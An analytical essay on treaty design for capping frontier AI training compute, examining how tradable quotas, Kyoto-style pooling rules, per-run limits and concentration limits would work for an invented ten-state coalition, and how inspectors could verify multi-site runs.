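Under a permit scheme, a developer could accumulate allowances by buying them, without governments agreeing to combine theirs. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Christoph proposes that a regulator cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits for these runs.

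Independent evaluators would judge the risk from each developer's safeguards, and a multiplier would raise or lower the number of permits it needed. Christoph gives no figures, but if the multiplier were 2 for a developer with weak safeguards, a run of 10^27 FLOP would require permits for 2 × 10^27. If it were 0.5 for a developer with strong safeguards, the same run would require permits for 5 × 10^26.

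Multipliers below 1 would let actual compute exceed the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, permits for 10^28 FLOP would cover 2 × 10^28 FLOP. A low multiplier would also have the same effect as pooling, because one developer could do a run that would otherwise require two to combine their permits. Christoph proposes no ceiling on a single run, so a rich company could use a large part of the year's permits on one model. He acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, and he expects some developers to split their work to stay below the thresholds.

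His plan offers poorer countries money from permit auctions, which could pay for auditors and testing facilities. It would not give them a model or computing time.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, analyse allowance trading mathematically. Their scheme covers inference (the use of finished models) and aims to save energy and help smaller companies. They reject a general cap on development compute as "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental" to research, so their paper does not support tradable training quotas. Their result is still useful here because it shows who ends up using an allowance once it has a price.

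Let x be the FLOP that a company uses and F its allowance. In their model the company's loss, a measure of its AI's errors, is x^(−k), where k sets how quickly errors fall as compute rises. Each FLOP costs a to perform, and an allowance for one FLOP sells for b. The company chooses x to maximise

−x^(−k) − ax + b(F − x).

The last term is income if it sells spare allowances and a cost if it has to buy them. Setting the derivative to zero gives

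x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

Without the scheme, b drops out and the company uses more. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, for instance, it uses 10 units instead of the 5 it would use under the scheme.

The solution does not depend on the allowance F. A company that receives 8 units sells 3, one that receives 2 buys 3, and both use 5. The initial allocation determines who pays whom but not how much compute each company uses. If states behaved like these companies, a small state with a generous tradable quota would earn income from selling part of it but would do no more training than a state with a small quota.

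The model leaves out the security reasons governments might have for keeping their quotas. It also assumes that even a little compute is useful, but a run that is far too small may produce nothing a state wants. Real trading in training quotas would therefore probably concentrate them more than this model suggests.

Two other features of Bornstein and Bedi's scheme would work poorly in a treaty. It bases each company's allowance partly on how much compute the company already uses, so the total could grow, and the same rule for states would reward those that trained most. It also lets companies save unused allowances for later years. A state with a quota of 4 × 10^26 FLOP a year could save for three years and then train a model with 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, as much as three such states could use by pooling their quotas. Saving does little harm when the aim is to limit total emissions, but a treaty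 meant to prevent dangerous models would need a limit on the size of each training run, whether the allowances were bought, saved or pooled. That limit would have to count actual FLOP, before any adjustment for risk.

### What counts as one run

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, or weights. This includes pre-training (the initial stage), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) and large searches for the best training settings. The definition does not mention location or ownership, so a process spread over three countries would still be one run. If ten partners divided a search among their data centres, their trials would apparently also count as one run.

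The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training after pre-training. This limit also applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 of those models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models but could not improve them substantially. The draft does not specify whether successive rounds of later training count together toward the limit. Inspectors could refuse a round above 10^22 FLOP, but smaller rounds would need no approval.

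Miotti's treaty bans the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a limit based on the compute needed to develop them, and does not define a run. A limit on systems covers joint projects better than a limit on runs, because the compute already used still counts when the model passes from one partner to another. The ban on possession would also stop a state from receiving an oversized model that somebody else had trained.

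The European Union's AI Act already counts compute cumulatively, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by another AI model. Scher and colleagues' definition seems to leave out synthetic data, because generating it does not change the parameters of the model that will learn from it. In a coalition, one member could generate the data and another could train the model, so a treaty should count the compute used for both.

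As a rough rule, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that changes another company's model as the provider of a new model if the changes take more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

The table applies a cumulative count to four centres in different countries. Three train a model together, and the fourth later fine-tunes it.

| Centre | Work | H100-equivalents | Days | Compute (10^24 FLOP) |
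|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pre-training | 1,000 | 50 | 4.32 |
| B | Pre-training | 600 | 50 | 2.59 |
| C | Pre-training | 400 | 50 | 1.73 |
| D | Fine-tuning | 1,000 | 20 | 1.73 |
| Total for the model | | | | 10.37 |

The finished model would exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP by almost 4 per cent, although no centre used even half of that amount. D's work took a fifth as much compute as the pre-training, so D would not become the provider of a new model under the European guidelines. A treaty would have to determine who is responsible separately from how much compute to count, or D's contribution could drop out of the total.

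The partners also need a common unit for counting operations, because chips can work with numbers of different lengths. An H100, for example, performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher, so a developer could not reduce its total by using shorter numbers. Miotti counts 32-bit operations and gives no conversion. The two drafts' limits of 10^24 operations are therefore not quite equivalent.

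### Checking work at several sites

An inspector who visited only centre B in the example would see 600 chips working for 50 days and find no breach, so somebody has to add up the work at all four centres. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would do this. It would receive every declaration, a register of chips updated every 90 days and, on request, saved copies of the model.

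Inspectors could use these copies, known as checkpoints, to link the stages. If the parameters at the start of D's work matched those at the end of the joint pre-training, inspectors would know that the two amounts belonged together. They could also repeat a sample of the declared training from one checkpoint, with the same code and data, and check whether the result was close to the next one. Koopmanschap and Barten found this kind of check in only three of the eight proposals they compared. Seven rely on on-site inspectors, and four would require an authority to approve large runs in advance.

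With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could restrict these connections so that a site can run existing models but not train new ones. For a joint project, inspectors could allow fast links between the declared centres and keep the restrictions everywhere else. The draft also treats chips in separate buildings as one cluster if their connections exceed 25 gigabits a second or if they work on a task together. Linking two small sites could therefore be enough to bring them under monitoring.

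Scher and colleagues think monitoring tools built into chips, secure enough to use against a competent government, are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use could not be verified. Inspectors would see code and data but could not take them away. Coalition partners would face a similar problem, because they would have to show one another enough of their work to agree on their total compute.

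Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into distributed training methods that could let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The rule might affect projects such as the French and British work on federated learning. Countries linking their national centres would therefore face more restrictions than those sharing one building.

The same article on research makes each state responsible for the part of a project under its jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. All three governments would have to prevent the forbidden work. A treaty could apply this rule to training, so that every state that hosted, funded or staffed an oversized joint run would be in breach, even if its contribution was small.

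## A ten-state coalition tested under four pooling rules

None of the draft AI treaties has both national quotas and a rule on pooling them, so the example below is invented. It uses round figures to make the effect of each rule easy to see.

Ten states each have a quota of 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year. An eleventh, a large power, has 2 × 10^27, as much as the other ten together. No training run may use more than 10^27 FLOP, counting all the compute that has gone into the model. The ten have built a shared data centre on the territory of one of them, the host. It has about 100,000 H100-equivalents and performs 10^20 FLOP per second, so it can finish a run at the limit in 116 days and use up all ten quotas in 231 days. That leaves 134 days in the year, enough for another run at the limit, so the ten could break the treaty without buying more chips.

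The example assumes a treaty without a speed limit, because the stricter of the two limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would rule this centre out.

### Four rules for the same ten quotas

The concentration limit in the last row of the table is 30 per cent of the group's total, which is an arbitrary figure.

| Rule | Largest run by the ten (FLOP) | Time at the shared centre | Runs at the limit each year | Most compute one member could direct in a year (FLOP) |
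|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 2 × 10^26 | 23 days | 0 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Sum only | 2 × 10^27 | 231 days | 2, or 1 at twice the limit | 2 × 10^27 |
| Sum and run limit | 10^27 | 116 days | 2 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Sum, run limit and concentration limit | 10^27 | 116 days | 2 | 6 × 10^26 |

Without pooling, none of the ten states can train a model with more than a fifth of the run limit, while the large power can do two runs at the limit every year. The ten can still share the data centre, as LUMI's members do, and each state would use up its own quota in 23 days on the whole machine.

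A ban on pooling would be hard to enforce. Five states could take turns training the same model, each for 23 days and within its own quota, and produce a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The run limit would not stop them, because the total does not exceed it. The treaty could count all the compute in a model against the quota of any state that continues to train it. The second state's total would then be 4 × 10^26 FLOP, twice its quota. But this rule would also stop a small state from adapting a published model that someone else had trained with 10^27 FLOP, and adapting such a model is the cheapest way for a small state to use advanced AI. If the treaty exempted published models, the five states could publish theirs after each turn. Governments may therefore be unable to prevent pooling and have to decide whether to regulate it.

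The rule in the second row copies Article 4 of the Kyoto Protocol. In the text published by the Centre for International Law, members of a group that keeps to its combined total "shall be deemed to have met those commitments". These are the commitments in Article 3, which limit only each country's total emissions. If a compute treaty put its quotas and its run limit in the same article and copied this sentence, a group that stayed within its combined quota would count as complying with both. The ten states could then put all 2 × 10^27 FLOP into one run at twice the limit.

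The large power would still have to keep each of its own runs to 10^27 FLOP, unless it also formed a group. If it joined with just one of the ten states, it would have 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP and could spend it all on one model. Copying Kyoto's sentence would in effect abolish the run limit for any state that found a partner.

If the treaty keeps the run limit separate from the pooling clause, as the Washington Naval Treaty kept its limit on each ship separate from fleet totals, the ten can do two runs at the limit, the same as the large power. Each run would use the allowances of five members. The treaty permits the eleven states a total of 4 × 10^27 FLOP with or without pooling. Without pooling, the world could have two models at the limit and ten trained with a fifth as much compute. Pooling could replace those ten with two more at the limit.

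The concentration limit does not affect a run that the members direct together. It is meant to stop nine members from signing their quotas over to the host, which would then be a second large power with 2 × 10^27 FLOP to use as it liked. Under the limit, the host could direct at most 6 × 10^26 FLOP by itself, and the rest would have to go into runs controlled jointly or by other members.

Drafters would have to define control, because all the compute is on the host's territory whoever ordered it. One workable test would count a run against any state that can start it, change it or copy the finished weights without its partners' consent. The ceiling should also be an amount of compute, not a percentage. Thirty per cent of seventeen such quotas is 1.02 × 10^27 FLOP, so in a group of that size one member could direct a whole run at the limit. The CFE Treaty's sufficiency rule avoided this problem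 by setting its ceilings as numbers of weapons.

### Unused quota

Suppose that before pooling only three of the ten states had enough chips to use their quotas. Those three used 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year, and the other seven let 1.4 × 10^27 lapse. Once the shared centre opens, it uses the full 2 × 10^27. The ten states' actual use more than triples, although their combined quota has not changed. Use by all eleven states rises 54 per cent, from 2.6 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The proposed bubble between the United States and Russia raised the same problem in the climate talks.

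How much this matters depends on how the negotiators chose the total. If they considered it safe for every state to use its whole quota, pooling only raises compute use to a level they had already accepted. If they expected many quotas to lapse, they set the total above the level they considered safe, and pooling removes the unused quota they were relying on.

The treaty could let states pool only as much as they had used in earlier years. This would cap the pool at 6 × 10^26 FLOP and remove the effect completely, but it would exclude the seven states that couldn't afford chips, which pooling helps most. A compromise would also count half of the unused amount. The pool would then be 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for one run at the limit instead of two, and each of the seven would still contribute to it.

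The treaty should also let unused quota expire at the end of each year. If the seven could carry it over, as Kyoto's parties could, they would accumulate 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP over three idle years. With the fourth year's quotas added, the pool would be 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for six runs at the limit, though the centre could finish only three in a year.

States with idle quotas might prefer to sell them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal by Larsen and others in which governments cap the production of chips and robots and sell permits that companies can trade freely. It argues that a few owners would keep the machines and only the proceeds would be spread more widely. These permits cover production, not training, but trade in training quotas would probably have a similar result. If the seven sold their quotas to the large power, it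 could do three runs at the limit instead of two. Actual compute use would rise by as much as under pooling, but the sellers would receive money instead of a model.

### When the large power joins the pool

If the large power joins the ten, the combined quota is 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If only the sum is capped, the group could put it all into one run at four times the limit. The shared centre would need 463 days for this run, but the quotas are valid for only a year. A large power with a million H100-equivalents of its own could finish it in 46 days.

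If a separate limit applies to each run, pooling does not allow larger runs. The eleven states could do four runs at the limit, the same number the ten and the large power could do as separate parties. The danger is that the large power ends up directing all four. If its partners' quotas had been unused, it would have doubled its own training by signing an agreement.

A concentration limit of 30 per cent would allow the large power 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, less than the 2 × 10^27 it has on its own, so it would stay out. At 50 per cent it would neither gain nor lose compute by joining, but might still join for its partners' money, engineers or electricity. Above 50 per cent it would gain compute. The CFE Treaty let the Soviet Union hold about two-thirds of its group's tanks. The same fraction here would give the large power 2.67 × 10^27 FLOP and leave the ten with enough for one run at the limit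 instead of two.

A single percentage therefore cannot suit both a group of equals and a group with a dominant member. The treaty could instead limit each member to its own quota or a fixed ceiling, whichever is higher. With a ceiling of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the host could direct up to three times its own quota, while the large power could direct no more than it had before.

### Article 4 rewritten for compute

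Paragraph 1 would need the most careful redrafting because it defines compliance. A compute version might read: "Parties that agree to fulfil their quotas jointly meet those quotas if their combined training compute does not exceed the sum of the quotas. The run limit applies to every model, whoever takes part in training it." The members' agreement would have to cover machine time and rights to the finished model as well as each member's share. Unlike the use of an emission allowance, a shared training run leaves the group with a valuable model that somebody must own.

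Paragraph 2 requires members to give notice of their agreement when they ratify. A compute group could give notice of its terms before each quota year, but every run above some threshold would also need approval before it began. If the large power had a veto over the ten states, like the one Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China, their right to pool would depend on the goodwill of a competitor. Inspectors should be able to refuse a run only on grounds listed in the treaty, such as an understated compute estimate.

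Under paragraph 3, the agreement lasts for the whole commitment period, and compute groups need a similar rule. If the ten finished a run at the limit in late April and six of them then left with their full quotas, the remaining four would have quotas totalling 8 × 10^26 FLOP and a finished run of 10^27 FLOP. Members should therefore stay until the end of the year or leave behind enough quota to cover their share of what the group has already used, which here is 10^26 FLOP each.

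Kyoto's five-year period would be too long for a fixed run limit, however. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall 243-fold in five years. The treaty body must be able to lower the limit while a pooling agreement is in force, and no group should be able to claim that it joined on the promise of larger runs. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body tighten thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days unless the executive council approved it.

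Under paragraph 4, a change in a regional organisation's membership does not affect existing commitments. A compute treaty should instead have a rule for every kind of group, under which a state that changes groups takes its quota with it at the start of the next year. Otherwise it could end up like the CFE Treaty, which still counted Poland on Russia's side after Poland joined NATO.

Paragraph 5, on fallback liability, makes each member responsible for its own level if the group misses its total. This works for emissions because each country produces them on its own territory, but pooled compute is all performed at one centre. Suppose the shared centre performs 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, 3 × 10^26 more than the group's total. If the treaty assigns compute by territory, the host has used 2.3 × 10^27 against a share of 2 × 10^26. Its nine partners have used nothing and are not in breach,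 although they helped pay for the centre and received its models. The agreement should instead divide each run among the members that took part, which in this case would put each of them 3 × 10^25 FLOP over its share.

Deducting the excess from the next allowance is a reasonable remedy here. At Kyoto's rate of 1.3 times the excess, the ten states would lose 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP from the following year's allowance and have 1.61 × 10^27 left, enough for one run at the limit instead of two.

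The same penalty would fail against an oversized run. Suppose the ten train one model with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP and do nothing else that year. They would be 5 × 10^26 below their combined quota, so Kyoto's paragraph 5 would not apply. Even if the treaty deducted 1.3 times the excess over the run limit, they would lose only 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP and could still do a run at the limit the next year. Some governments would gladly accept that loss for a model that nobody else may build. If any member then published the weights, the breach would be permanent. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

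The shared centre adds less than 1 per cent of the run limit to the count each day, so inspectors who checked it weekly could stop an overrun before it passed about 6 per cent. Sastry and colleagues list multiparty control of risky training runs as an enforcement tool. In the example, the centre's chips could require weekly authorisation from, say, seven of the ten members. This would restrain a host acting alone, but it might fail if the host tried to seize the building, and it would do nothing if all ten members wanted the larger model.

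If a forbidden run finished anyway, the treaty would need other remedies: supervised deletion of every copy of the model, a ban on using it, and loss of the right to pool for several years. Every state that took part in the run or received the model should be responsible for the whole breach.

The ten could not escape joint liability by citing their internal agreement. Schiele explains that the European Community's declaration to the climate secretariat did not specify which obligations belonged to the Community and which to its members. Other countries could therefore hold all of them to the whole Protocol, because a party cannot use its internal law to excuse a breach of a treaty. Since joint liability seems harsh on a small member whose host has cheated, the treaty could release any member that reported the breach before the run passed the limit. This would also give each partner a reason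 to watch the machine closely.

Paragraph 6, on regional organisations, should also cover the company or consortium that operates the centre. The treaty should state that a group has no quota of its own, because a slip like the separate entry for the European Community in Kyoto's list could double a group's allowance. If the treaty listed the group with 2 × 10^27 FLOP and charged the shared centre to that entry, the ten states could still use their own quotas at home, and their real total would be 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

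### Arguments for and against compute bubbles

Supporters of pooling can argue from equal access. The ten states have the same combined quota as the large power, but without pooling none of them can build a model more than a fifth as large as the large power can. Garrido-Merchán describes a "compute divide" between the few organisations that can train at the frontier and everyone else, including academic researchers, smaller firms and most of the world's population. Individual quotas below the run limit would write this divide into law.

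A simpler way to equalize access is to lower the run limit to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. All eleven states could then train models of the same size without pooling. The large power would probably refuse, since it would have to give up the larger models its quota allows. But if the parties believe even runs of 10^27 FLOP are risky, a lower limit is the better answer to the complaint about fairness.

Equal access also depends on how the treaty sets the quotas. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong review of the Plan A proposal, predicts that national caps on robots will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious formula on which China and the United States would settle. Caps per head would reduce China's lead in robots, while the Americans would object to caps based on existing stocks. For chips, their interests would probably be reversed. Quotas per head would leave a country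 of five million people with very little, so it would need partners. If every state received the same quota, a coalition could recruit five microstates to gain an extra run at the limit each year.

The cost argument for sharing training runs, made in the OECD article on mid-sized economies, is weaker under a quota treaty than without one. If each of the ten states built its own centre to use its quota in 231 days, each would need about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be the same 100,000, so pooling saves no chips. It does give the ten states two models at the limit instead of ten smaller ones that would largely duplicate one another, and it requires one team of scarce engineers instead of ten.

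Inspectors would also have fewer sites to watch. Ten national centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be at the limit of what satellites detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Electricity records would show a centre's load but not its purpose, since factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. Scher and colleagues consider sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide.

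Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small centres. They propose "compute accounting", in which an operator records what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. The shared centre has 876 million chip-hours in a year. The ten quotas use 556 million, leaving 320 million for running finished models and maintenance. A third run at the limit would take 278 million and would fit in that remainder, so inspectors cannot take the operator's word for how it is used. To rule out even a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, they would have to verify all but about 3 per cent of the year's chip-hours. This is demanding, but much easier in one building with permanent access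 than in ten countries.

The advantage disappears if members also keep their national centres, because inspectors would then have eleven sites to watch instead of ten. A treaty could require states that pool to close or declare their other large sites, but a single large centre can still break the limit faster than small ones.

The hardest of these questions is whether it is good to have more states at the frontier. Plan A, which the review quotes, argues that global oligarchy or dictatorship is much less likely if many companies in many countries have similarly powerful AI. But more holders also mean more chances of theft and misuse, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more.

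In the example, the size of the trade-off depends on what happens to the finished model. If the ten states decide jointly and keep the weights at the shared centre, pooling adds one decision-maker alongside the large power. If each member takes a copy, eleven governments have models at the limit. Most of the protection against a monopoly comes from having a second decision-maker, so distributing ten copies adds much more risk than benefit. But members without a copy depend on the host to keep the service running, as small European countries would have done under the 2025 American rule. A backup copy in a second member state, under the same joint controls, would reduce this dependence without spreading the weights widely.

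Bubbles could also become blocs. The proposal by Phillips-Robins and colleagues is subtitled *How to Build the Future of AI in the Free World*, and it is easy to imagine a rival coalition with a similar slogan. If a large power could direct its partners' compute, every five small allies with idle quotas would allow it one more run at the limit, which would give it a strong reason to recruit them. A rule that holds a large power to its own quota removes this incentive.

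Even if a treaty banned pooling, allied states would still share chips, engineers and secrets. The treaty could limit the size of groups by capping each group's combined quota at the run limit. The ten states would then form two groups of five, each with enough quota for one run at the limit. They would lose no training compute, could still use the same data centre with separate accounts, and would have no reason to recruit more members.

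Erosion of the cap is the most serious objection with respect to the total, because none of the four rules stops pooling from putting idle quotas to use. Only a discount on unused quota or a lower total would do that. Pooling also erodes the cap politically, because ten governments that have spent billions on a centre that must stop training after 231 days a year will want larger quotas and perhaps a higher run limit. The large power would want the same with or without a bubble, though, and states that gain nothing from the treaty have little reason to stay in it. If the ten left, their centre could perform 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, more than the treaty allows any party, and they might never have built it without permission to pool.

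Hardware growth could undermine the quotas faster than pooling would. The Plan A scenario would allow the United States 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, which could perform 10^27 FLOP in 200 seconds at the rate used here. Weekly checks on the size of a run would then be useless, and only controls built into the chips could stop a run in time.
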